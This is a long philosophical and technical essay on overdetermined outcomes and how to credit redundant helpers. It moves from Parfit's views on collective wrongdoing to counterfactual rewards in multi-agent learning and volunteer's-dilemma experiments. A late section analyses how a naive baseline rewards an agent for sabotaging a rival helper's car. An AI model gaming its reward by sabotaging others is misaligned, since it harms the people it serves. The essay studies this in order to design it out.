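The account helps with large groups whose members have never met. Petersson's example is the collapse of the cod stock off Newfoundland, which may well have been overdetermined. If so, each crew could say that the cod would have disappeared just as fast without its catch. The crews need not have shared a union or a plan. A crew belongs to the set because its fishing tended to destroy the stock, and without such a causal link there would be no basis for saying that it took part. The members of such a set don't have to be agents. Bad salmon and a brain haemorrhage are both bad for a man if each would have killed him at the same moment, even though neither participates in anything.

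A referee asked Petersson about a version in which X's shot also saves someone else's life. Petersson says that X then acts rightly because saving that life outweighs the tendency to kill that the shot creates, though the tendency still counts against the shot. If X could have saved the life without creating this tendency, the shot would have been wrong. Petersson claims that people who reject the second mistake because of Case One are committed to this view, not to the value of joining in. He does not claim that it is the best moral theory.

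He also doubts that the pair harms the victim by Parfit's own measure. To find out what the two shots did together, we have to imagine that the pair did not occur. Parfit imagines that nobody shoots. But the pair also does not occur if only one person shoots, and that world is closer to the actual one. In that world the victim dies anyway, so the pair did not harm him either. The same doubt applies to the pair of deliveries. Their joint contribution is 10 if we imagine both helpers staying home, and 0 if we imagine only one staying home. There are good practical reasons to stipulate the first comparison, but the idea of "what they did together" does not determine which one to use.

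### Parfit's change of mind

Parfit's view was already shifting when he corrected *Reasons and Persons* for a 1987 reprint. He had originally written that someone who has done the best he can, given what others do, may still have failed to do what he ought. Such a person should have asked whether he belonged to a group that could have done better and, if he could, persuaded it to act. In the corrected text, Parfit wrote that each person in this position has acted rightly, and that the fault may lie only in what they did together. He added that he had come to prefer appealing to the effects of single acts where many small harms add up.

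Parfit (1988), in *What We Together Do*, goes further. He recalls having said that it is a mistake to ignore the effects of what people do together, and then writes that "the mistake was mine: we never need to appeal to these effects". The unfinished March 1988 draft defends act consequentialism, on which the right act is the one with the best outcome. Parfit marks the draft as very rough from partway through the discussion of overdetermination, and he only summarizes one later section. His verdict on the two shooters falls in the rough part, so it is better evidence of where his thinking was going than of a settled view.

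Much of the draft depends on a distinction between two kinds of rightness. An act is objectively right if the agent ought to do it given all the morally relevant facts, and subjectively right if she ought to do it given what she has reason to believe at the time. Parfit illustrates the difference with ten miners trapped by rising water, who are equally likely to be in either of two shafts. Closing the first floodgate saves all ten if they are in one shaft and none if they are in the other, and closing the second does the reverse. Closing a third gate saves nine wherever they are. Closing either of the first two saves five on average, so we ought to close the third. Yet this act is certain to be objectively wrong, because closing one of the other gates would have saved all ten.

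Parfit says that objective rightness comes first in theory but has little practical importance. When people decide what to do, or whom to blame, they should ask about subjective rightness. We therefore blame nobody when we say that a group acted wrongly in the objective sense. A group can act wrongly in this sense even if each member acted rightly, just as several people can be strong together although each is weak. Parfit thinks that only individuals can be blamed.

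### Slopes, flat valleys and lower peaks

Parfit uses a map on which higher ground represents better outcomes to show how a group can fail when none of its members does. Each agent can move only by changing her own act. With two agents, one can move them north or south and the other east or west, but they can move diagonally only if both change their acts. Suppose they have not reached the summit. If one of them could have taken them higher by changing her act alone, they are on a slope and she has acted objectively wrongly. If neither could have taken them up or down alone, they are in a flat valley. If either would have taken them down by changing her act alone, they are on a lower peak.

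The two shooters are in a flat valley, since the victim dies even if one of them holds fire. The lower peak comes from a problem that Donald Regan raised against act consequentialism. Two people each choose between two acts. If both choose the first, the outcome is second-best; if both choose the second, it is best; and if their choices differ, it is bad. When both have chosen the first, neither can improve the outcome alone, so each has acted rightly by that theory's standard, although together they could have done better.

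Parfit treated these as separate problems in his book, but in the draft he thinks they are nearly the same, because in both cases only a joint change would help. The practical difference is the risk of trying alone. In a flat valley, one person can try for the best outcome without doing harm, and might succeed if the other person tries too. On a lower peak, trying alone makes things worse, so each person needs to predict what the other will do.

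The drum and tool case shows how easily a valley can become a peak. The driver has no water if neither agent comes or if only one does. Counting only her need, the agents are in a flat valley when both stay home. If we also subtract 2 for the burden of each trip, a lone trip lowers the total from 0 to −2, while two trips raise it to 10 − 4 = 6. Both staying home is now a peak, though a lower one than both going. Parfit similarly observes that when too few people vote to secure the right result, each extra vote makes the outcome slightly worse if voting is a burden.

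The two full deliveries look different on the map. With the costs included, the outcomes are:

| | B delivers | B stays home |
|---|---|---|
| A delivers | 6 | 8 |
| A stays home | 8 | 0 |

When both deliver, either could have raised the total from 6 to 8 by staying home. By the standard of the 1988 draft, each has therefore acted objectively wrongly. The two together have also acted objectively wrongly, since they could have arranged for only one of them to go. If we leave out the costs, all three outcomes with a delivery are worth 10, and no better outcome is available.

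The parallel between Case One and the two deliveries is therefore inexact. The shooters together did something terrible that they could together have avoided. The strongest objection to the helpers, who together did something good, is that one trip was unnecessary.

### What the two shooters deserve

According to the 1988 draft, the shooters acted objectively wrongly together, but neither did individually. Parfit thinks it doesn't matter morally whether each of them killed the victim, because killing is wrong only if it shortens a life, and neither shot did that. He therefore doesn't settle the dispute about whether each shot was necessary for a slightly different death. In a note on another case, he argues that changing when and how someone dies is not enough to count as killing, because a doctor who saves a patient's life also changes when and how the patient dies.

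What each shooter deserves is a separate matter. On what Parfit calls the Causal View, blame depends partly on what an agent did and how much harm he caused. On the Kantian View, it depends only on what he intended and tried to do. Parfit admits that our feelings often follow the Causal View. Someone who runs upstairs after leaving a baby in the bath may think that he does not yet know how badly he has acted. Parfit nevertheless sides with the Kantian View, because he does not believe that desert can depend on luck. (He adds that nobody deserves anything, since intentions are partly a matter of luck too, so his support is conditional.)

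He then considers three versions of the shooting. If both men shoot by coincidence, each intends to kill and has reason to believe he will do harm. Each acts wrongly in the subjective sense, and it would not be unjust to punish each as much as a successful murderer. If the men agreed beforehand that both would shoot, and neither would have shot without the agreement, each did wrong when he agreed, because he made it likely that the other would shoot.

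In the last version, the men have no agreement, but each is certain that the other will shoot. Objective and subjective rightness then coincide, and act consequentialism gives no reason to condemn either shot for its effects. Parfit appeals to motives instead. The men might be obeying orders or trying to shield each other from sole responsibility, and acting from such motives may deserve blame, depending on the details. This is the weakest part of his case, because most people would say it is wrong to shoot someone who is about to die from another bullet, whatever the shooter's motives. Jackson replies that real shooters are never completely certain. That covers most real cases, though Petersson's fishing crews may be an exception.

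Parfit gives a further reason for preferring single acts. He imagines that you arrive to find the water-cart half full, either because rain ran in from a gutter or because other people poured water in. He asks how this difference could affect whether you should add your pint, and it seems that it couldn't. By the same reasoning, if B finds that the driver already has enough water, B has no more reason to add five litres if that water came from A than if it came from a storm.

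According to the summary of the missing section, an appeal to groups still depends on the effects of single acts. We have to identify the group's members by picking out the people whose acts have some real effect. We might measure the strength of a member's reason by her share of the total effect, but that is acceptable only when the average effect equals the effect of one more act. Parfit still sees one use for thinking about groups. Someone who finds it hard to care about her own tiny contribution to a city's smog may care more once she thinks of herself as one of the people causing it.

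### Two helpers, with and without knowledge

Suppose first that A and B don't know about each other, and that each has good reason to think nobody else is coming. Each expects to turn an outcome worth 0 into one worth 10, at a cost of 2. Every view considered here implies that each has reason to go. Parfit could add, on his 1984 view, that the trips are part of a benefit the two produce together, and that neither helper believes the group is too large. On his 1988 view, he would say that each trip was subjectively right but, counting costs, objectively wrong. Petersson could add that each delivery had a tendency to relieve the driver, which counts in its favour even though she would have been relieved without it.

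The views differ more about credit. If Parfit's Kantian View applies to praise as well as blame, A and B each deserve as much credit as a helper who came alone. Parfit warns against dividing a fixed amount of blame, since his two murderers do not each deserve half the blame a single murderer would, and the same should hold for thanks. But suppose C had also set out with five litres and had a puncture on the way. C intended and tried to do what A did, so on the Kantian View C deserves as much credit as A. Anyone who thinks the driver owes more to A must hold some version of the Causal View, which makes it matter again whether A's redundant delivery was a cause.

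Suppose that A and B each know that the other will deliver five litres whatever happens. Parfit's two views agree here. In 1984 he would say that each knows the group is too large and has no reason to join it, and in 1988 that each would be wasting 2. Petersson's tendency is still present, because A's water would be enough for the driver whatever A believes about B. But he leaves open how to weigh a tendency against other effects, so he need not say that A should go. Only someone who values participation for its own sake has a reason to send both, a conclusion that Eggleston thought Parfit could not accept.

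This assumes that each helper knows what the other will do. If A and B both stay home because each expects the other to go, the driver gets no help. Often they know only that both could help. They then have to settle who goes, and the table gives no reason to prefer either. Parfit discusses such choices where people cannot communicate. Two people who must both choose heads or both choose tails will probably choose heads, because it is the obvious choice. A and B need something similar, such as an expectation that whoever is nearer will go.

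They might also have agreed to go together because the road is dangerous and neither would have set out alone. By the time they reach the driver, each delivery is redundant, as before. But if A had refused to go, B would have stayed home too and the driver would have had no water. A's agreement therefore made a difference of 10, and so did B's, just as each shooter's agreement made a difference in Parfit's second version. Each receives 0 if we calculate their rewards from what they poured into the can, but 10 if we calculate them from the decision to set out.

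## How agents behave when only the difference is paid

These rewards may change what A and B do next time. Suppose they decide separately, the rewards depend on what each pours into the can, and each agent cares only about its own reward minus the 2 it spends on a trip. The table gives A's result and then B's.

| | B helps | B stays home |
|---|---|---|
| A helps | −2, −2 | 8, 0 |
| A stays home | 0, 8 | 0, 0 |

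An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no single agent gains by changing only its own. Both agents helping is not an equilibrium, because either would do better by staying home. Neither helping isn't one either, since either could gain 8 by going. In the two remaining outcomes exactly one agent helps. The helper would give up 8 by staying home and the other would lose 2 by joining in, so both outcomes are equilibria. They are also the best outcomes available, worth 8 after costs rather than 6 or 0. (When there are several needs to choose from, agents can settle on an equilibrium that isn't the best outcome.)

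### The same incentives as a shared reward

Under a shared reward, both agents receive the full 10 whenever the driver gets her water, and the table becomes:

| | B helps | B stays home |
|---|---|---|
| A helps | 8, 8 | 8, 10 |
| A stays home | 10, 8 | 0, 0 |

These figures give A and B the same reasons to act as those in the first table, although they look much more generous. If B helps, A gets 8 by helping and 10 by staying home, so A still loses 2 by making the trip. If B stays home, A still gains 8 by helping.

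We turn the shared rewards into counterfactual ones by subtracting from each agent's reward the value of the outcome without that agent. When B helps, this value is 10 whatever A does, so A's rewards of 8 and 10 become −2 and 0. When B stays home, the value is 0, so A's rewards of 8 and 0 do not change. Doing the same for B gives the first table again.

The proof for any number of agents is equally short. Let z stand for what everyone else does, and suppose agent i is choosing between two acts, x and y. The counterfactual reward for x minus the counterfactual reward for y is

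[G(x, z) − G(without i, z)] − [G(y, z) − G(without i, z)] = G(x, z) − G(y, z)

The subtracted term cancels, leaving the difference under a shared reward. The agent's own costs are the same under both rewards. Since this holds for every z, it also holds on average when the agent is unsure what the others will do, so the two rewards have the same equilibria. The proof assumes that i's act does not change z. If A could disable B's car, doing so would raise A's counterfactual reward from 0 to 10 but leave its shared reward at 10.

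Li and colleagues prove a matching result for agents that learn by many small adjustments. Replacing the shared reward with the difference leaves the average adjustment unchanged, provided that the imagined outcome without the agent does not depend on what the agent did in that trial. This is compatible with their complaint that a shared reward reinforces redundant agents. The shared reward reinforces A's redundant trip by 8 in one trial but reinforces staying home by 10 in another, so A eventually learns to stay home under either reward. Subtracting can make individual trials less misleading, but Li and colleagues guarantee less noise only when the subtracted figure is a better baseline than zero.

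A can therefore infer from its reward of zero that, given what B did, it could have stayed home and saved 2, but not that the trip was worthless. The Shapley value would split the reward equally, leaving each agent with 3 after costs, so neither would have a reason to stop.

### When both stop at once

But B can draw the same inference. Suppose both agents deliver water, see that they would have done better at home, and stay home the next time someone breaks down, so that driver gets nothing. Each agent then sees that a trip would have earned 8, so both go the time after, and the cycle repeats. The outcomes alternate between 6 and 0, averaging 3, although 8 was available every time. Each agent chooses the best response to what the other has just done, but the other changes its behaviour at the same time.

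On Parfit's map, stopping together is a diagonal move that takes them from 6 down to 0.

Taking turns solves the problem. If A reconsiders first and stays home, B's next trip earns 10 and B keeps going. More generally, when one agent gains by changing its act, the value of the outcome minus everyone's costs rises by the same amount. Agents who change one at a time therefore keep raising this total until they reach an equilibrium. Li and colleagues' guarantee, which they describe as idealised, likewise covers only training in which one agent updates while the others stay fixed. Random delays also help. If A and B each have a 50% chance of reconsidering after every breakdown, there is a 50% chance that exactly one of them does, and they settle down after two rounds on average.

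A different problem arises if making a trip does not reduce an agent's reward. A then gets 0 for helping alongside B and 0 for staying home. Both agents helping is now also an equilibrium, but only because neither would gain or lose by stopping. While B is reliable, A's reward gives it no reason to keep helping, and any other influence, however slight, could end its trips. A shared reward would not prevent this, since A would get 10 either way. The driver is safe for the moment, because B's trips earn 10 whenever A misses one. But the pair has lost its spare helper, and the only change in the rewards is that B's has gone up.

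### Identical agents who can't coordinate

Suppose the agents are identical, they cannot communicate, and nothing singles one of them out. Any reasoning that leads A to help will also lead B to help, so they can't arrange for only A to help. Each can still help with some probability p.

With n agents, a trip earns the value of the need, b, only if the other n − 1 all stay home. The chance of that is (1 − p)^(n−1), and the trip costs c in any case. Staying home earns 0. If helping were better on average, everyone would help, and if it were worse, nobody would, and neither of these is an equilibrium. The two options must therefore be equally good:

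b(1 − p)^(n−1) − c = 0, so p = 1 − (c/b)^(1/(n−1))

With b = 10 and c = 2, this gives:

| Agents | Chance that each helps | Chance that nobody helps | Average number of trips | Average value minus costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% | 1.60 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 55% | 9% | 1.66 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 16% | 17% | 1.64 | 5.1 |
| 100 | 1.6% | 20% | 1.61 | 4.8 |

A single agent would always go, and the outcome would be worth 8. Adding a second agent who can't coordinate with the first lowers the average to 6.4, mostly because both go 64 per cent of the time.

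Surprisingly, the driver is more likely to be left without water when more agents could help. Each agent must be indifferent between going and staying home, so the chance that all the others stay home must equal c/b, which is 20 per cent, whatever the group's size. The chance that nobody helps is this 20 per cent multiplied by the chance that the remaining agent also stays home. As the group grows, each agent becomes less likely to go, so the product rises towards 20 per cent.

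This equilibrium is unstable if the agents differ even slightly and learn from experience. Suppose A helps 79 per cent of the time and B helps 81 per cent. A's trips now lose 0.1 on average, so A helps less often, while B's gain 0.1, so B helps more often. The gap widens until B always goes and A never does, which is one of the two best outcomes. Exact copies that always adjust in the same way never develop this gap. Diekmann and Przepiorka (2018) argue in *Heterogeneous Groups Overcome the Diffusion of Responsibility Problem in the Volunteer’s Dilemma* that differences between members also help larger groups find a volunteer.

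Agents can sometimes coordinate on an outcome that stands out, as Parfit's two people do by both choosing heads. In another of his examples, two rescuers who can't communicate save ten people if both choose B or both choose C, nine if both choose A, and nobody otherwise. Parfit thinks they should both choose A because, though slightly worse, it is the only good outcome that isn't tied with another. The roadside game also has two tied best outcomes, in which either agent A or agent B goes alone, and a slightly worse untied one, in which both go. But Parfit's method fails here because an agent who expects the other to go does better by staying home, so the two agents need a rule that treats them differently.

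### The volunteer's dilemma in the laboratory

Social scientists call the shared-reward version of this game the volunteer's dilemma, which Andreas Diekmann described in 1985. Everyone in a group receives a benefit if at least one person volunteers, but each volunteer gives something up. The experiments below paid people the shared reward, but a counterfactual reward creates the same incentives, so the results also bear on how people might act under one.

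The formula predicts that as the group grows, each person will volunteer less and the group will be more likely to have no volunteer. According to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), experiments support the first prediction but typically not the second.

Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer’s Dilemma*, found this pattern in groups of 2, 3, 6, 9 and 12 people who played the game 20 times. Volunteering cost a quarter of what each person stood to lose if nobody volunteered. Larger groups had lower volunteering rates, as predicted, but they ended up with no volunteer less often. Goeree and colleagues explain this with a model of noisy choice, in which people usually pick the better option but make more mistakes when the options are close in value. The book chapter *Application* fits this model to their data. The last two columns of the next table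 are calculated from the volunteering rates, assuming people choose independently.

| Group size | Each volunteers: equilibrium | Each volunteers: fitted model | Nobody volunteers: equilibrium | Nobody volunteers: fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 67% | 6% | 11% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 13% | 13% |
| 6 | 24% | 31% | 19% | 11% |
| 9 | 16% | 24% | 21% | 9% |
| 12 | 12% | 20% | 22% | 7% |

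Mistakes move everyone's rate of volunteering towards one half. In a pair, people should volunteer more often than that, so mistakes make failure more likely. In a group of twelve, mistakes produce extra volunteers, which makes failure less likely because only one is needed.

Individuals also differed more than the basic model allows, so Goeree and colleagues tried adding personal motives to it. One was warm glow, an extra satisfaction from volunteering. Another was duplicate aversion, a dislike of volunteering when someone else also volunteers.

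Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, tested much larger groups. Her 648 participants played once, for a benefit of 10 euros each and at a cost of 5 or 8 euros. At the lower cost, 31 per cent volunteered in groups of 3, 20 per cent in groups of 15, 23 per cent in a group of 39 and 21 per cent in a group of 103. The formula gives 29, 5, 2 and 1 per cent, so it works well for the smallest groups but badly for the rest, where volunteering hardly fell as the groups grew. The higher cost reduced volunteering significantly only in groups of 3, from 31 to 20 per cent. All the groups of 15 or more had at least one volunteer, but only 67 per cent of the low-cost groups of 3 did, and 41 per cent of the high-cost ones. She had just one group at each cost for the two largest sizes, so the individual rates there are more informative than whether the group had a volunteer.

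The extra volunteers left people better off than the equilibrium would have. In the group of 103, total earnings were 90 per cent of what they would have been with exactly one volunteer. But this depends on every member receiving the benefit. About 22 people spent 5 euros each, 110 in total, and the group received 1,030. If those 22 had driven out to help one stranded person whose need was worth 10 euros, they would have wasted about 100. The incentives are the same in the volunteer's dilemma and the roadside case, but duplicated effort does far more damage in the roadside case because only one person benefits.

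Letting people see whether someone has already volunteered prevents duplication but also encourages them to wait. Kopányi-Peuker describes an experiment by Babcock and colleagues in which groups of three had two minutes to find a volunteer, and the round ended as soon as one came forward. About 84 per cent of groups found a volunteer, roughly two-thirds of them in the last moments.

### Online workers and language models

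The clearest departure from the formula comes from a field experiment by Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025), *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*. They hired more than 2,000 online workers to rate user comments for hate speech, then asked for a volunteer from each team to rate 30 more. Every member was promised 0.90 euros if at least one person agreed. Between 51 and 55 per cent volunteered, whether the team had 3, 30 or 300 members. A team of 300 would therefore have more than 150 volunteers for a job that needed one, each with a counterfactual contribution of 0. A second experiment with 2,733 people gave almost the same rates.

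The workers did respond to incentives. When the bonus depended only on their own work, 68 per cent agreed to continue, compared with 27 per cent when there was no bonus. They also knew how big their team was, since 93 per cent could recall its size. They underestimated the chance that somebody else would volunteer, putting it at about 70 per cent on average in the larger teams, where it was practically certain. But this error can't explain the result, because the workers who were most confident of another volunteer were also the most likely to volunteer themselves, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. Hillenbrand and colleagues suggest that people don't want to seem selfish when they think most others are helping. Another possibility is that people who intend to volunteer assume that others are like them.

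Hillenbrand and colleagues suspected that the purpose of the work mattered, since the ratings were for real research. In a further experiment, they told some of the 338 people that nobody would use the extra ratings. Volunteering among these people fell from 72 per cent in teams of 3 to 55 per cent in teams of 30. When the ratings had a use, it fell from 73 to 64 per cent, which was not statistically significant. With only about 85 people in each group, the difference between the two falls is weak evidence that purpose made people ignore team size.

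Language models also respond less to the cost than the formula predicts. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) had copies of small open-weight models play the volunteer's dilemma with each other for 200 rounds. As the cost rose from 12.5 to 87.5 per cent of the benefit, volunteering fell from 81 to 70 per cent in models with only pretraining, and from 46 to 34 per cent in the most fully trained versions. For three players who meet once, the formula predicts a fall from 65 to 6 per cent over the same range. Repetition may explain part of the gap, because players who meet again can take turns. Three players in strict rotation would each volunteer a third of the time whatever the cost, but the average rates don't show whether the models did this.

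### Zero pay and willing helpers

A person who drives out with water and gets nothing for it may decide not to come again, even when nobody else is available. The equivalence between counterfactual and shared rewards partly answers this concern. Under either reward, a redundant trip leaves A worse off by 2 than staying home, so an agent that compares its options has no more reason to stop helping under one reward than under the other.

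But this holds only for agents that have already joined the scheme. In the equilibrium where everyone helps with the same probability, each agent's counterfactual reward minus costs averages 0, while under a shared reward it averages 8. An agent would therefore leave the counterfactual scheme for any alternative worth more than 0.

A designer can fix this without encouraging duplicate trips, because a payment that doesn't depend on what an agent does won't affect its decision. Suppose A and B each receive 5 for being on call. If both help, each ends up with 3, but either could have kept the full 5 by staying home. Refunding the cost of each trip, by contrast, makes the redundant trip free and returns the agents to the costless case, where they have no reason to stop or continue.

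People may also react to the size of a payment without working out what they would have received otherwise. Someone who feels cheated by a zero would behave like the participants with duplicate aversion. The field experiment is somewhat reassuring, since 27 per cent of the workers volunteered with no bonus, and those who expected others to volunteer too were keener than the rest. However, Hillenbrand and colleagues never told workers that their help had turned out to be unnecessary, so the experiment doesn't show how people would react to learning this.

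Another reply is that a reward need not express praise. We can give A no reward for the second delivery and still thank it, just as Parfit separates which act was best from whom to blame. This separation is complete for software that responds only to its reward, but not for people, because they value thanks. If A values being thanked at more than 2, it will make the trip even when it knows that B is on the way. We can avoid this by thanking only helpers who had good reason to think the driver needed them. A would then deserve thanks if it set out without knowing about B, but would gain nothing by making the trip when it knew B was on the way.

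## When a second helper earns something: failure, timing and the choice of baseline

Until now, every helper who set out has arrived. On a remote road a helper's car can break down too, so suppose each trip succeeds with probability q, independently of the other. If only A goes, the expected value of the outcome is 10q. If both go, the driver is left without water only when both trips fail, which has probability (1 − q)². B's trip therefore adds

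10[1 − (1 − q)²] − 10q = 10q(1 − q)

This is the value of the need multiplied by the chance that A fails and B succeeds. It is exactly zero in the special case where q is 1.

| Chance that each trip succeeds | Expected value, one trip | Expected value, two trips | Added by the second trip | After its cost of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.5 | 4.4 | 1.9 | −0.1 |
| 60% | 6.0 | 8.4 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
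| 90% | 9.0 | 9.9 | 0.9 | −1.1 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0 | −2.0 |

A backup is worth sending only if the chance q that a trip succeeds is between about 28 and 72 per cent. It is worth sending at 60 per cent, for example, but at 90 per cent it adds too little to justify the second trip. Very unreliable helpers also make poor backups, because B often fails when A does.

A reward equal to the expected contribution rewards B for the value of its trip as a backup. A is equally a backup for B, so if each has a 60 per cent chance of arriving, each earns 2.4. Together they earn 4.8 for an outcome worth 8.4 on average. The missing 3.6 is 10 multiplied by the 36 per cent chance that both arrive, which is when the driver's relief is overdetermined.

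The formula holds only if the two trips fail for separate reasons. If the only thing that stops A is a flood that also closes B's road, B never gets through when A doesn't, so B's trip adds nothing however often A fails. Someone choosing a backup should therefore prefer a helper who comes by another route, even if that helper is slightly less reliable.

### Paying in advance or after the fact

We can give B its reward of 2.4 for setting out, or wait and reward the difference B actually made, which is 10 if B arrives and A doesn't, and 0 otherwise. If each helper arrives 60 per cent of the time, B earns 10 on 24 per cent of its trips, which also averages 2.4 per trip. An agent that cares only about its average reward will behave the same way under either arrangement. A person who dislikes risk may not, because under the second arrangement about three trips in four earn nothing and leave them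 2 worse off.

Paying in advance requires the designer to estimate q well and to check that B really tried, since B receives the money whether or not any water arrives. Paying afterwards avoids both requirements, but B's reward for the same competent trip is then 10 or 0 depending on whether A's car broke down, so a single payment is a poor measure of how useful it is to have B on call.

Moghaddasi's firefighting simulation computes its training reward after the fact. It replays one step of the fire with and without an agent's treatment, using the same random events both times, and credits the agent for the burning it prevented in the fire that actually happened. Estimating an action's average effect takes many replays with different random events. In one test, 256 replays of each possible action still left too much noise to rank an agent's actions.

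Philosophers of science have studied the expected version as a way to reward researchers. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, treats reward schemes as ways to distribute resources among research programs so that society benefits as much as possible. Under a scheme he calls Marge, a scientist's expected reward is the amount by which she raises her project's chance of success, multiplied by the total reward. B raises the driver's chance of getting water from 60 to 84 per cent, so with a total reward of 10, B's expected reward would be 2.4.

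A scientist can respond sensibly to Marge only if she knows what the others are doing. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, tested how much this matters by simulating 500 scientists choosing between two projects. The projects had the same payoff and the same maximum chance of success, but one needed more people to reach that maximum. When the scientists could see everyone's choices, they divided themselves much as Strevens's model predicts. Muldoon and Weisberg then limited how far each scientist could see. At half the distance needed to see everyone, most scientists chose the easier project, and at less than a third, nobody worked on the harder one. The same thing can happen on the road when B doesn't know that A is coming. If trips succeed 90 per cent of the time, B expects its trip to be worth 9 when it is really worth 0.9.

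### A standby who would have stepped in

Suppose again that every trip succeeds, but B waits in the nearest village with five litres of water and will set out only if A doesn't. As when B saw the full can and turned back, A's contribution is 10 if we hold B's act fixed and 0 if we let B react.

The figure that holds B's act fixed shows whether the driver's water depended on A, given what everyone else actually did. The water did depend on A, since nobody else brought any. If B is free to react, the figure shows what A's decision to go changed, and that decision made no difference to the driver's water. A needs this figure when deciding whether to go, and a donor needs the same kind of figure before paying for a service that someone else was ready to provide.

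Choosing the wrong baseline can distort A's incentives. The proof that counterfactual and shared rewards give the same incentives assumed that A's act doesn't alter what the others do, but here it does. If we hold B's act fixed, A earns 10 for going and 0 for staying, although the driver gets her water either way. With this baseline, if A's trip costs 6 and B's still costs 2, A would go and keep 4. The total after costs would then be 10 − 6 = 4, whereas it would be 8 if A left the job to B. If the baseline instead lets B react, A earns 0 for the trip and stays home.

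That 0 is a little too low, because A saved B a journey and G counts only needs. If we subtract 2 from the outcome when B has to make the journey, the outcome is worth 10 with A's delivery and 10 − 2 = 8 without it, so A contributes 2.

The reactive baseline is unreliable when each agent is the other's standby. Suppose A and B will each go only if the other doesn't, and each is certain to notice. Whichever goes earns 0, because the other would have gone instead, and loses 2 on the trip, so each would rather leave it to the other. But if both do, the driver gets no help, and it is no longer true that either would have stepped in. So the designer can't treat B's willingness to step in as fixed, because it depends partly on what B expects to earn.

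The problem is simpler when the agents decide in a fixed order. If A has already refused and can't change its mind, B's delivery makes a difference of 10. *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) studies teams of this sort, such as a chain of language models in which each model sees what the earlier ones wrote. It holds the earlier agents' acts fixed and lets the later agents respond. An agent's credit is the team's expected reward after its act minus the expected reward just before it.

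Suppose A goes half the time, and B steps in on 80 per cent of the occasions when A stays home. The expected outcome is 10 if A goes and 8 if A stays home, so the expected outcome before A decides is 9. Going therefore earns A a credit of 1, and staying home earns A −1. The gap of 2 is the value of the need multiplied by the 20 per cent chance that B would not have helped the driver if A had stayed home.

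### Removal, default acts and averages

Deshmukh and colleagues compare A's action with A's average behaviour, whereas we have so far compared A's presence with A's absence. Designers of learning agents use both comparisons, and a third that replaces the agent's action with a default one.

Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, describe the wonderful life utility in this more general form. The designer picks one of the agent's possible acts in advance as the default, and the agent earns the value of the actual outcome minus the value if the default replaced its actual act. If the default is staying home, the result is the same as removing A. If the default is delivering, A earns 0 whenever it delivers, even if nobody else does, and −10 if it stays home when nobody else comes.

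Removing an agent doesn't always correspond to something the agent could have done. In *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, agents choose which night of the week to visit a bar, and the reward compares each agent's choice with a row of seven zeros, which represents not attending on any night.

Tumer and Wolpert call the averaged version the "aristocrat utility" because it measures how an agent's actual act compares with its average one. It holds the other agents' acts fixed and subtracts the average outcome over everything the agent might have done, weighted by the probability of each act. If A delivers half the time and B has stayed home, this average is 5, so A earns 5 for delivering and −5 for not delivering.

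| What happens | A's reward: removal | A's reward: default is delivering | A's reward: average, if A delivers half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both deliver | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A delivers | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Only B delivers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither delivers | 0 | −10 | −5 |

When both deliver, A earns 0 in every column, since B's water is enough whatever we imagine A doing instead. A's incentives are also the same in every column. Delivering earns A 10 more than staying home if B is absent, and nothing more if B is there. Tumer and Wolpert point out that this holds for any choice of default act.

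The columns differ much more if we read them as credit. A sole rescuer earns 10, 0 or 5 for the same rescue, depending on the column. Under the averaged baseline, the reward also shrinks as A becomes more dependable. If A delivers 90 per cent of the time, it earns 1 for a delivery that nobody else would have made, and if it always delivers, it earns 0. That is acceptable in a training signal, since an agent that already does the right thing every time has nothing to change, but it would be absurd as a measure of gratitude.

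The average is attractive because it removes more noise. Tumer and Wolpert show that, under some approximations, it gives an agent the clearest signal available from any reward of this form. They also concede that it can be hard to compute, so a designer might settle for a default act or estimate the average instead. COMA, a method that Foerster and colleagues published in 2018, estimates it with a critic, a program that learns to predict the team's results for each action an agent could take. As Moghaddasi explains, COMA averages the critic's predictions for everything the agent could have done, giving likelier actions more weight. It then subtracts this average from the prediction for what the agent actually did, and the result is the agent's credit. If the critic's predictions were perfect, A would still earn 0 for a redundant delivery. But if the critic wrongly predicted 9 when A stays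 home and B delivers, and A delivers half the time, A would earn 10 − 9.5 = 0.5 for that delivery.

Moghaddasi also describes D++, a method for tasks that succeed only when several agents act together. If the driver's car needs two people to push it and only A has come, removing A changes nothing, so A gets no signal that coming was useful. D++ adds imagined copies of A and measures the improvement. With one copy the car moves, so A receives credit for being there. D++ doesn't help with the two deliveries, because a driver who already has ten litres gains nothing from an imagined third helper.

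### Blocking a rival

If A's credit depends on B being absent, A has a reason to keep B away. Suppose A lets the air out of B's tyres the night before, then delivers the water alone. If we calculate A's reward by removing only its latest act, the delivery, B's tyres are still flat in the imagined world, so A earns 10 instead of 0.

The sabotage doesn't harm the driver when trips always succeed, because she gets her water from A, but when they succeed only 60 per cent of the time, she loses her backup. We can also calculate the reward by removing everything A did, including the sabotage, and letting B act as it would have without A.

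| | Both set out | A disables B's car and goes alone |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's chance of getting water | 84% | 60% |
| A's expected reward, removing only the delivery | 2.4 | 6.0 |
| A's expected reward, removing A's whole history | 2.4 | 0 |

If we remove only the delivery, sabotage more than doubles A's reward while making the driver worse off. If we instead remove A's whole history, B's car works in the imagined world, and the expected outcome without A is 6. The sabotaged outcome is also worth 6, so A earns nothing. Sabotage now lowers A's reward by 2.4, the same amount the driver loses. A can't make the world without A worse, because it contains nothing A did, so A can raise the reward only by improving the actual outcome.

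Both parts of the change are necessary. The wonderful life utility needs no model of how the others react, which *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems* describes as a crucial strength. But B never left the village in the actual history, so if we set all of A's acts to zero and leave B's as they were, the driver still has no water, and A receives 10 for the sabotaged delivery. To prevent this, we need a model of what B would have done.

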